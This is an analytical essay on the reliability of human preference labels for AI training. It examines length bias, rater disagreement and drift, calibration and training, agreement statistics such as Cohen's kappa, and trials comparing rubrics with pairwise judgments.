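A longer list of principles would still leave raters some freedom. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that a principle can be perfectly clear and still leave open what it requires in a particular case, so someone has to judge. This is a good reason to doubt that any guideline could settle every comparison, but it gives no reason to expect that raters will decide the remaining ones by length.

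### Why raters split

Disagreements between raters can also show what they base their judgements on. *Diverging Preferences* analysed two public datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed more than mildly on about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely reasons for disagreement, sometimes more than one per pair. The table shows the main reasons.

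| Likely reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Length was the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, but they inferred the reasons from the answers. Raters with the same taste may also disagree about a long answer because they interpret "helpful" differently, and a researcher reading the two answers would also attribute that to length. The category for unclear tasks covers only unclear user requests, so the table has no category for unclear guidelines.

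A sample of disagreements is also poorly suited to detecting a bias that all raters share. If every rater of a pair chose the longer answer because it was longer, the pair would count as agreement and be left out of the sample. The analysis does suggest that raters differ considerably in how they respond to length.

Some projects remove pairs on which raters strongly disagreed before they release their data. The original version of HelpSteer2 left out such pairs, and *Diverging Preferences* had to recover them. Removing them makes a dataset look more consistent, but it keeps every pair on which the raters made the same mistake.

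The researchers also cite a finding that a person's judgment of whether an answer is correct almost perfectly matches their judgment of its overall quality. This could mean that accuracy decides most choices, but it could equally be a halo effect. A halo effect would fit better with the results of Hosking and colleagues, who had different people judge errors and overall quality and found that factual errors carried little weight.

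### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues studied how much pooled labels depend on which raters a project keeps. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored prompts for harm and the less consistent raters gave lower scores. In their main result, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

An appendix describes a simulation in which five raters judge each prompt. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the main figure combines the two, filtering out inconsistent raters changes fewer verdicts than that figure suggests. Some of these changes may also reflect only a small shift in the average score, which can change the verdict for a prompt close to the cut-off of 50.

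PluriHarms measures a rater's consistency by how much their scores vary across prompts on the same theme, because raters didn't score identical prompts twice. The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how closely the rater's scores clustered, and a ratio well below 1 counts as consistent.

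A careful rater could do badly on this measure. One prompt in the dataset is about how a school records and shares students' grades, and another is about what personal details it records about them. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to find the second more harmful. A rater who agrees will give two prompts on the same theme different scores, which raises the ratio. A rater who judges by topic alone, giving every question about school records the same score, will look more consistent. Filtering might therefore keep raters who rely on a surface cue. If such raters tend to give high scores to anything on a worrying topic, this would help explain why the consistent raters were stricter.

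Projects can't easily avoid inconsistent ratings by hiring different people. In the study, age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether harm scores depend on a prompt's wording. Across three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except for wording, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2 per cent of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), so the changes seem to have had no consistent direction.

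Only one pair, about tampering with a nuclear reactor, had clearly different averages, at 79.6 and 64.7. The higher-scoring version included the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters may have reacted to the more frightening wording. They may also have lacked the expertise to see that the two requests were equally dangerous, or disagreed with the researchers that they were.

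A survey of 15 people, which the researchers do not present as a controlled experiment, gave similar results. It used two pairs of prompts about harm, and the average score shifted by 17.7 points with the wording. The shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025). But only about 13 per cent of participants, which would be two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. That seems too few to produce so large an average shift.

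For other items, the survey changed the question itself, from how much people "like this answer" to how much they "prefer this response". This is closer to changing a guideline, but the reported results on wording cover only the prompts about harm.

### How much longer the chosen answers are

If raters drift towards long answers, the chosen answers in a dataset should be longer than the rejected ones. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that chosen texts in HH-RLHF averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of only about three words. They also found almost no correlation between what raters chose and positive sentiment or polite phrases.

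The difference is surprisingly small for a project that left "helpful" so open, and is evidence against the idea that a vague guideline always produces a strong preference for length. But the average gap is a poor measure of how much weight raters gave to length. The lengths seem to include the conversation before the final answer, which is the same for both texts, so the gap is larger relative to the answers alone than to these averages.

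The gap also depends on how much the two answers differ in length to begin with. If they differ by *d* characters and the longer one wins a share *p* of the time, the average gap is *d* × (2*p* − 1). Very different habits can therefore produce the same 16 characters:

| Difference in length between the answers | Longer answer wins | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 characters | 90% | 16 characters |
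| 80 characters | 60% | 16 characters |
| 400 characters | 52% | 16 characters |

The dataset also mixes two tasks. Raters looked for the more helpful answer in some comparisons, while in others they judged replies to attempts to provoke the model into harmful output, where a brief refusal may be best. If raters favoured long answers in the first task and short ones in the second, an average over both would hide much of the effect of length.

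Oprea and Bâra also tested whether length helps predict a rater's choice. Their best reward model picked the answer the rater had chosen in 72 per cent of pairs when given only the text, and in 75 per cent when also given the length of each answer. A measure of toxicity raised the figure to 78 per cent. Length carried some information about what raters wanted, but less than toxicity did.

Length mattered more clearly in comparisons of answers to clinical cases. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones and tended to score lower on the safety parts of a rubric. The safety scores make this stronger evidence than length alone, because they suggest that the longer answers didn't win by being safer. They don't show whether raters preferred those answers because the question was unclear, because they liked detail or because they had trouble spotting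 the dangers.

### Taking length out of a ranking

Analysts can also estimate the effect of length with the formula in the theory section and then remove it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one such method, the length-controlled win rate, which takes the length term out of the regression that predicts preferences. The adjusted results matched the Chatbot Arena rankings more closely. However, those rankings come from people's votes, which may also favour length, so a closer match doesn't prove that the adjustment removed all of the bias.

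Suppose that model A beats model B in 60 per cent of votes, or log-odds of 0.41, and usually writes longer answers. To estimate the weight of length, an analyst compares how often A wins when its answer is much longer than B's with how often it wins when the two are about equal in length. If length contributes 0.5 on average, removing it leaves −0.09, so A's win rate falls to 48 per cent and B ranks higher. The analyst could add headings, lists or bold text to the regression in the same way.

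This correction is right only if the extra length had no value. If half of the length's contribution came from useful information, the analyst should remove only 0.25, which leaves A ahead with 54 per cent of votes. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it measures the length of an answer but not its usefulness. Comparing answers from the same two models doesn't solve the problem, since A may write more on the questions where it has more useful information to give.

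*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes research on LLM judges in which the researchers tried to separate length from content. They attribute the success of longer answers mainly to the extra information in them, and propose comparing answers of similar length. But they measured information statistically, by how unpredictable the text is, and unpredictable text needn't be useful or true. By this measure, the five paragraphs about cake tins contain plenty of information, and the mistake counts as part of it.

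*compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French voting site's data, acknowledges that stylistic bias is hard to separate from users' real preferences when prompts are open-ended. It also cites evidence that the opening of an answer can disproportionately influence people's judgments. The site has released its data partly so that other researchers can study such biases and try to correct for them.

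A preference for style may not need correcting on a public site, where visitors vote for whatever they like. A ranking that removes the effect of style estimates which model people would choose if the answers looked alike. That may be more useful to a company that told its raters to put accuracy first, but the original ranking may be better for a company that wants to know which product people enjoy.

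Released data would be more useful for studying the role of instructions if each label came with the version of the guideline that the rater had read. A company that rewrites its guideline could also give a sample of old answer pairs to new raters from the same pool, with half reading the old version and half the new one. Both groups would judge the same answers and have similar tastes, so if raters gave less weight to surface features under the new guideline, that would suggest the instructions caused the difference.

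## Trials of rater training, worked examples and calibration

Besides rewriting the guideline, a project can change how raters judge by training them, showing them anchor examples (items with an agreed label and a reason) and calibrating them. Calibration means getting raters to interpret the criteria the same way and checking that they continue to do so. These measures often make raters agree more, but they may not make the labels more valid, because raters who discuss their work could come to share a preference for answers that look thorough.

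### A calibration round, step by step

Suppose a project has six raters and wants them to put accuracy first. A full round of calibration could run as follows:

1. The project leads choose 40 pairs of answers and write down the right label for each, with a reason. The better answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half.
2. Each rater labels all 40 pairs alone. After a discussion, their labels would no longer show how each of them had read the guideline.
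3. The raters meet to discuss the pairs that split them.
4. The leads revise the guideline to settle the questions that came up.
5. The raters label 40 new pairs alone, because the old ones would partly test whether they remember the discussion.
6. If the second round goes well, the main work begins. The leads mix in pairs that a rater has already labelled (hidden repeats) and pairs with known answers, and don't tell the raters which they are.

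*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* suggests using the discussion to ask whether a disagreement comes from the design of the task, from a mistake or ambiguity in the guideline, or from the raters' personal judgment. Each cause needs a different remedy. In the cake-tin example, a clearer definition would help only a rater who took "helpful" to mean "thorough". A rater who overlooked the false claim needs time or tools to check it, and one who cares more about the greasing advice needs to know whether the project shares that priority.

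A meeting that covers only disagreements can miss the worst labels. If all six raters chose the long false answer, they won't discuss that pair. The leads can catch the error only because they wrote down the right label beforehand, so they should add such pairs to the agenda.

The checks during the main work can miss the same problem. The table shows how a rater who always picks the longer answer would do on each check, compared with one who clicks at random.

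| Check | Always picks the longer answer | Clicks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats | Same label every time | Same label half the time |
| Agreement with raters who share the habit | Complete | 50% |
| Known answers, longer one is right | 100% | 50% |
| Known answers, shorter one is right | 0% | 50% |

Hidden repeats, like the consistency filter that Ghafouri and colleagues used, catch carelessness but not a steady habit. Pairs with known answers reveal the habit only if the project scores the two kinds of pair separately, because the rater in the table would get 50 per cent overall and look like someone who was guessing. The project also needs a fair number of these pairs. A score of 80 per cent on 40 pairs has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is small enough to spot a rater who never picks the shorter answer but not one who slightly favours longer answers.

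### Anchors that separate the cue from the criterion

The cake-tin pair, with its short correct answer and long false one, would make a good anchor example. The guideline would label the short answer as better and give the reason: "The user asked about the area, and the long answer gets it wrong. Its advice on greasing doesn't make up for that." The two answers differ in many ways, so without this reason, a rater might conclude that short answers should be rated higher.

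A second anchor should therefore show a long correct answer rated above a short false one. A third could show how to rate two correct answers, one of them padded, so that raters know whether length alone should affect their ratings.

Suppose the guideline has four anchors, and the better answer is both correct and longer in all of them. The anchors then fit both the rule "pick the accurate answer" and the rule "pick the thorough answer". Raters who infer different rules will choose differently when a long answer is false, and each will believe they are following the examples. Ten more anchors of the same sort wouldn't help, but one in which the better answer is correct and shorter would rule out length as the rule. Similarly, if the longer answer is right in every practice pair, raters who judge by length will get feedback that they are doing well.

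Parmar and colleagues found that people copy phrases from the examples in their instructions, and examples may also affect what raters notice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two raters judged whether uses of "rather than" in research papers annoyed them. The instruction page included an invented annoying sentence that rejected a straw man, an alternative nobody would choose. The researchers later tested whether annoying sentences tend to reject straw men, and they acknowledge that their example may have drawn attention to this feature.

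There is some evidence that worked examples help LLM judges. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of preference labels for training reward models. For each new pair of responses, they searched for similar pairs that people had already labelled and put those in the judges' prompt. A reward model trained on the resulting labels scored 0.9 points higher on average across benchmarks than one trained on labels from judges that saw no examples. Human raters might also benefit from seeing similar examples, though the study didn't test this.

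### Cohen's kappa, and what it misses

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, so projects often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the study of "rather than", one rater found 91 of 989 passages annoying, the other found 66 annoying, and 19 annoyed them both. Neither rater was annoyed by 851 passages, so they agreed on 870, or 88.0 per cent. If each had assigned the same number of "annoying" labels at random, both would be expected to mark a passage 0.6 per cent of the time (9.2% × 6.7%) and neither to mark it 84.7 per cent of the time (90.8% × 93.3%). Chance agreement is therefore about 85.4 per cent, and kappa is (0.880 − 0.854) / (1 − 0.854), or 0.18.

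Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, is 0.86 for the same labels because its correction is much smaller when one label is rare. Both figures are valid, since the raters agreed that most passages were fine but seldom agreed on which were annoying. A difference in threshold alone doesn't explain this disagreement, because most of the passages that annoyed the more tolerant rater didn't annoy the other.

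Kappa can also be high when the labels are wrong. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs like the cake-tin pair, in which the shorter answer is always right. The longer answer appears first in half of them. Both raters pick the longer answer in 92 pairs and the shorter one in 2. They disagree on the other 6, with each rater picking the longer answer in 3 of them. They therefore agree on 94 per cent of pairs. Each picks the first answer about half the time, so chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.88. Most projects would consider that very good agreement, but each rater was right on only 5 pairs.

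Kappa also depends on how the project labels the choices. If it used "longer" and "shorter" instead of "first" and "second", kappa would drop to 0.37, because two raters who each pick the longer answer 95 per cent of the time would agree on 90.5 per cent of pairs by chance. A simpler method is to count how often each rater picks the longer answer and compare the count with the known answers.

*Maximizing Signal* describes a real case in which raters agreed closely on questionable labels. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make raters agree. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels were poor if they were meant to reflect how violent a programme seems to viewers, but they might have been right for a project meant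 to count every fall and blow.

Calibration doesn't guarantee agreement either. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, had three people score 209 recorded conversations with an AI customer-support agent on eight qualities. The raters attended a calibration meeting and could see anchors for scores of 1, 3 and 5 as they worked. Even so, their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was close to zero on every quality, ranging from −0.15 to 0.08.

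The researchers attribute the result to most recordings scoring near the top of the scale, which left little variation for the statistic to detect. But the raters also had different standards after the meeting. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.74 and another 4.85 on a five-point scale. The study had no uncalibrated group, so the gap might have been even larger without the meeting.

The same study shows how known-answer items can inflate a project's agreement figures. Fifty-seven of the recordings had planted faults, such as added noise. The raters' scores for audio clarity had an average correlation of 0.47 with these recordings included, but only 0.07 for the natural conversations alone. The raters could hear the planted faults but agreed little about the natural conversations, so a project should calculate agreement on its ordinary items separately.

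### Training raters in a shared standard

Psychologists who study job appraisals have tested rater training for decades. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds. The most relevant here is frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard for each quality they score.

In *Beyond rating accuracy*, Gorman, Jackson and colleagues describe a typical 45-minute training session. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the points on its scale, then describes behaviour that would earn different scores. Participants watch a practice video, score it and discuss their scores as a group. The trainer then explains what the scores should have been and why. In a calibration round for preference labels, raters would likewise label practice pairs and then hear the right answers.

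They pooled four studies in which 471 students scored two videos of executives meeting a subordinate. The researchers had randomly assigned 302 to this training and 169 to a control session of the same length. Both groups heard the researchers' definitions of each quality, but the control group watched a general video about assessing performance instead of practising. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from the examples, practice and feedback.

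Training helped the students most with identifying poor performance, and where they were trained made little difference. If the first result carries over to preference labels, training may help raters notice a bad answer more than it helps them choose between two good ones. But the students saw videos of only one strong and one weak executive, so the result may depend on those two videos.

Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the 1994 review with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The gains were largest when researchers measured accuracy by whether raters could tell people apart on a given quality or by whether they had correctly noted what people did.

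These studies usually define accuracy as closeness to scores set by experts. For the two videos, three graduate students with experience of such assessments scored each video separately and then agreed on final scores. Gorman and colleagues list several problems with this method, including that experts often disagree and that studies define the "true" score differently. For preference labels, experts who are impressed by a polished manner could pass that taste on to the raters, and the study would count this as a gain in accuracy.

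In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) come closest to showing which parts of the training improve validity. They separated its components and compared them with a carefully designed control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings strengthened the effect. Teaching raters the content of the standard increased their agreement but not their accuracy. A calibration session in which someone talks through the guideline may therefore raise kappa without improving the labels. Practice pairs with feedback are more promising, especially because raters in ordinary projects rarely find out which of their labels were wrong.

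Warning raters about common errors can backfire. Stamovlis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, cites earlier research in which such warnings improved accuracy less than frame-of-reference training did and led raters to develop response biases. Raters who hear that they are too generous may mark everyone down. Similarly, raters who hear that people favour long answers may reject good ones for being long. A project that gives such a warning should check for overcorrection by including known-answer pairs in which the longer answer is right.

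Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they judged trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. With groups that small, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, roughly 0.8 of the standard deviation between individual raters. The surgeons may also have already shared a standard for a good knot, whereas most of the students in the pooled studies had never rated anyone's performance.

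Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested brief training on a task with a clear question: whether a person or a language model had written a text. Without training, people did no better than guessing on text from GPT-3 (released in 2020). The researchers tried detailed instructions, annotated examples and paired examples, but accuracy reached only 55 per cent at best and did not improve significantly across stories, news articles and recipes. Participants understood the question but had no reliable way to answer it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had more success with their grid-world training, perhaps because participants could calculate the answer once they knew the rule.

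### Clearer criteria compared with tools for checking

If raters rely on length because facts take too long to check, training them in the criteria will achieve little. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project compared, imperfectly, such training with making facts easier to check. Its raters labelled pairs of answers under three conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels.

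In the first condition, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw LLM-written notes on the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge that pair. In the last, raters followed the project's full protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants. The protocol required them to search the web when a task involved checking facts and to have an LLM run any code whose correctness was in question, but raters made the final decision.

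| What raters had | Reward model's average score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before the new labels | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The notes added 0.7 points and the full protocol another 2.1. The same raters worked under all three conditions, on different pairs, so differences in expertise between groups can't explain the result. This is the best evidence so far that the effort of checking matters more than unclear criteria, at least for these raters.

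This evidence is still fairly weak. Before the comparison, the researchers trained reward models on each of the three sets of pairs, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from the notes could therefore be mostly a difference between sets, but the gain from the full protocol is too large to dismiss that way. The protocol also gave detailed guidelines for each type of task and required raters to check, so it made the criterion clearer as well as making checking easier. The requirement to check may have mattered a great deal, since the people in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely made even an easy check.

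The scores also measure the labels only indirectly, through the reward model trained on them. Better labels should produce a better reward model, but benchmarks that emphasise correct answers will favour labels from raters who checked facts. The project could have measured validity directly by giving raters pairs with known answers under each condition. If half of those pairs had a short correct answer, the results would also show whether the notes or the tools did more to reduce the cue weight.

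### Changes over a session or a project

Training and anchors may wear off, and tired raters may stop checking even when they know they should. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for falling accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat or lorry. Accuracy averaged 94.9 per cent, but for 18 workers it fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. If everyone had been equally accurate throughout, chance would have produced about one such drop.

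That is still fewer than one worker in a hundred, on a short and easy task. More worryingly for quality control, nine of the eighteen had passed the attention checks. Ten checks spread over a session can easily miss a temporary lapse. One of these workers got nine of the ten right, even though their accuracy fell to about 15 per cent for a stretch in the middle of the session before it recovered.

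These drops show that accuracy can fall even when the question is very clear, as it is in CIFAR-10H. They don't show that raters turned to surface cues. A worker who stops looking carefully at photographs mostly adds noise, whereas tired raters who compare answers could all start judging by length. Fatigue may therefore be a greater concern for preference labels than for image labels, but this is an inference from how the tasks work.

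Experts' judgments can also get worse during the working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. They also describe an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. As the workday went on, the trainees' drafts generally became less similar to the versions checked by senior staff, with a partial recovery around midday. The recovery suggests that breaks help, although similarity between reports is only a rough measure of accuracy.

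Changes over a longer project are harder to detect with hidden repeats. In the study of "rather than", each repeat came from earlier in the same batch, so the repeats couldn't show how one rater's labels shifted between batches. Some of the first day's items should therefore be repeated on later days.

Raters can also drift in opposite directions. In a later set of passages for the same study, one rater was annoyed by 17.9 per cent of recent uses, up from 11.5 per cent in the main set, while the other was annoyed by 5.0 per cent, down from 8.3 per cent. Averaging the two raters would have hidden most of this change. The passages were different, which may explain some of the change, but the researchers suspect that the first rater had become more sensitive through practice, an effect this rater had also noticed.

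The researchers shuffled passages from different sources so that a change in a rater's standard would affect all of them about equally. A company that compares two models should do the same. If raters judge every answer from the old model in March and every answer from the new one in May, a shift in their standards will look like a difference between the models. Keeping the mix steady also helps, because people may apply a category more readily when examples of it become rare. The researchers therefore kept some older papers, which almost never annoyed anyone, in the second batch.

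Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the preferences of raters under sustained psychological strain drift toward answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, especially when the user is distressed. If so, the drift should grow as raters see more disturbing material.

They use a simple formula to show how this could affect pooled labels. If strained raters supply a share *f* of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing the warmer answer by *δ*, the overall preference for that answer rises by *f* × *δ*. If *f* is 20 per cent and *δ* is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. In the theory section's formula, this is a cue contribution of about 0.12, compared with 0.8 in that section's example.

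Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider raters whose judgments are correlated because they share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material. If the raters are in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 of them provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes a 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

These numbers are all invented, and the proposal includes no data from raters. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material. Nobody has shown that the same strain affects preference labels. A company that recorded what each rater saw and when could look for the predicted trend, but the trend alone wouldn't prove the cause, because the mix of prompts may have changed over that time.

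An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign raters to an hour of disturbing or neutral prompts, with proper support for those who see the disturbing material, and then have everyone label the same pairs of equally sound answers that differ only in warmth. A rater who chooses the warmer reply because a distressed user may need it is applying the intended criterion.

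## Trials of rubrics against overall judgments

Even after training and calibration, the rater still makes a single overall choice. A rubric replaces that choice with separate scores on a list of criteria, which a formula turns into a result. This should limit preference drift, because a rater who has to say whether an answer gets the area right can't award those points for its headings. But in the largest direct comparison of the two methods, lawyers seemed to do much better without a rubric, although length may explain much of that result.

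### A rubric for the cake tins

Suppose the sponsor replaces "Pick the more helpful answer" with five criteria for judging answers to the question about the batter. Answer A is short and correct, while answer B is long and wrongly says the two tins hold the same amount.

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the cake will be thinner in the square tin | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives the right reason: the square tin has the larger area | 3 | 3 | 0 |
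| Puts its answer in the first few lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds sound advice about baking this cake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes a false statement that would affect the cake | −3 each | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | 8 | −1 |

The weights set in advance how much good advice can make up for a mistake. Advice earns at most one point, so B could add ten more tips on greasing without catching up. Without the deduction, the rubric would only award points, so extra text could raise a score but never lower it, which would favour long answers.

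A carelessly written rubric can make things worse. Suppose the sponsor instead lists five yes-or-no criteria worth one point each: addressing the question, giving a reason, offering practical advice, having a clear structure and avoiding errors. Even if the rater notices that B's reason is false, B loses only the point for accuracy and scores 4. A scores 3 because it lacks advice and a clear structure. A would win only if accuracy were worth more than two points.

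The first rubric also tells raters the right answer, so any improvement in their labels could come from easier checking or from a clearer criterion. The same problem affects most trials of rubrics.

### Lawyers comparing legal documents

For *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as drafting a reply to a motion or listing the steps to close a share purchase. The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, with points for substance, structure and style, and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

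To know which documents were better without relying on either method, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write every document from a prompt that set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Each lawyer alternated between methods, scoring three documents against the rubric in one task and choosing the better document in each pair in the next, with no ties allowed.

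| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher level wins a single comparison | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the three levels in the intended order and −1 if it reverses them. The researchers calculated it for each task after pooling all the lawyers' judgments, which explains how choices that followed the intended order only two-thirds of the time could produce a correlation above 0.9. The lawyers made about 17 choices between each pair of levels in each task. If 17 independent raters are each right 66.9 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 93 per cent of the time.

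The rubrics still did poorly when their scores were pooled. Average rubric scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" in only 57 per cent of tasks, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Yet where several lawyers happened to score the same document, their rubric scores agreed moderately well (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), another case in which agreement is weak evidence of validity.

Most of the criteria didn't separate the documents. When the researchers compared scores on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. "Excellent" documents earned more points than "good" ones in 13.3 per cent of comparisons and fewer in 11.1 per cent. Deductions don't explain this, since removing them changed the order of the lawyers' scores very little. The rubrics may have been too narrow. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80 per cent matched one of the six qualities in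 the prompt, but most of those matched completeness, so a document that handled an ambiguous clause well might earn nothing extra for it.

All eight LLM judges the researchers tested also followed the intended order more often when choosing between documents than when using the rubric.

### Reversing which document is longer

The better documents were almost always longer. "Excellent" ones were typically about twice the length of "intermediate" ones. Always picking the longer document would have given the intended answer in 99.3 per cent of the lawyers' comparisons, a higher rate than any lawyer in the study achieved. A rubric that stopped raters from rewarding length would therefore have looked like a failure on this test, because it would have removed a cue that was nearly always right.

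The researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which the lower-level document was longer. They kept the "excellent" document and generated a new version of the other, aiming to make it longer than the "excellent" one by as many words as it had been shorter. If the original documents had 1,000 and 600 words, for example, the new version would have about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 choices between these altered pairs.

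| Comparison | "Excellent" wins when longer | "Excellent" wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Against "intermediate" (180 choices) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Against "good" (120 choices) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 choices | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original advantage came from length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changed. With *Q* for everything except length and *L* for length:

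Win rate when longer = 50% + *Q* + *L*

Win rate when shorter = 50% + *Q* − *L*

*L* is half the difference between the two rates, or 13.3 percentage points, and *Q* is the remaining 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66 per cent of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The 95 per cent interval for that share is wide, from about 44 to 94 per cent.

The lawyers may have used length as a surface cue. They spent a median of less than two minutes choosing between two legal documents, and the researchers accept that some of this speed may reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer one. In the original comparisons, a larger gap in length didn't make the lawyers significantly more likely to choose the longer document. If they had valued the extra content, one might expect a gap of 2,000 words to matter more than a gap of 200.

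The other reading is that longer legal documents are better because they deal with more exceptions and explain more of their reasoning. The follow-up can't rule this out. A model told to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add useful analysis, even if its prompt still asks for "intermediate" work. If so, the lower-level document had improved, and the lawyers who switched to it were right to switch.

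If longer documents covered much more of what a client needs, rubrics concerned mainly with completeness should have rewarded them, but the lawyers' scores barely did. GPT-5.4, one of the LLM judges, gave "intermediate" documents an average of 9.4 points before deductions and "excellent" ones 10.3, about 10 per cent more points for roughly twice the text. This favours the first reading, unless the extra text was valuable in ways that the rubrics didn't list.

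Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher level 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those with 20 years or more. This casts doubt on whether the intended order reflected true legal quality, since the most senior lawyers would be unlikely to be the worst at recognising it. Perhaps they were less impressed by length, but the groups were fairly small and the study wasn't designed to compare them.

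On the researchers' assumption, the lawyers would choose the "excellent" document 57.0 per cent of the time if length favoured neither side. This would narrow the gap with the rubrics' 54.2 per cent from nearly 13 points to about 3. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of comparisons and length may also have affected the rubric scores. A direct test would have lawyers use the rubrics to score the lengthened documents. If lengthening hurt the "excellent" documents much less under the rubrics than in the pairwise choices, the rubrics would have reduced the weight lawyers gave to length.

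### Good rubrics and bad ones

The quality of a rubric can matter more than the decision to use one. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers that judges are likely to misjudge. In many pairs, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Without seeing the answers, experts wrote a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes-or-no questions. Two people drafted each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on.

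Two people then judged a random sample of 100 pairs. They chose the right answer 92 per cent of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61 per cent of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. The same people used both sets of rubrics, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference. But they weren't asked to judge without a rubric, so the results don't show whether even the experts' rubrics beat an overall judgment.

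LLM judges did face all three conditions:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric, which was possible because the researchers had chosen misleading pairs. The prompt without a rubric told judges not to let length influence them, but that instruction wasn't enough. A good rubric would probably help less on ordinary pairs.

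In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the missing rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3 per cent passed and the one that asked for the rate failed. In another case, a user wanted code to convert database queries of one kind into another "to handle all the cases". The experts' rubric required an answer to say that this was impossible. The generated rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, and it rewarded an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

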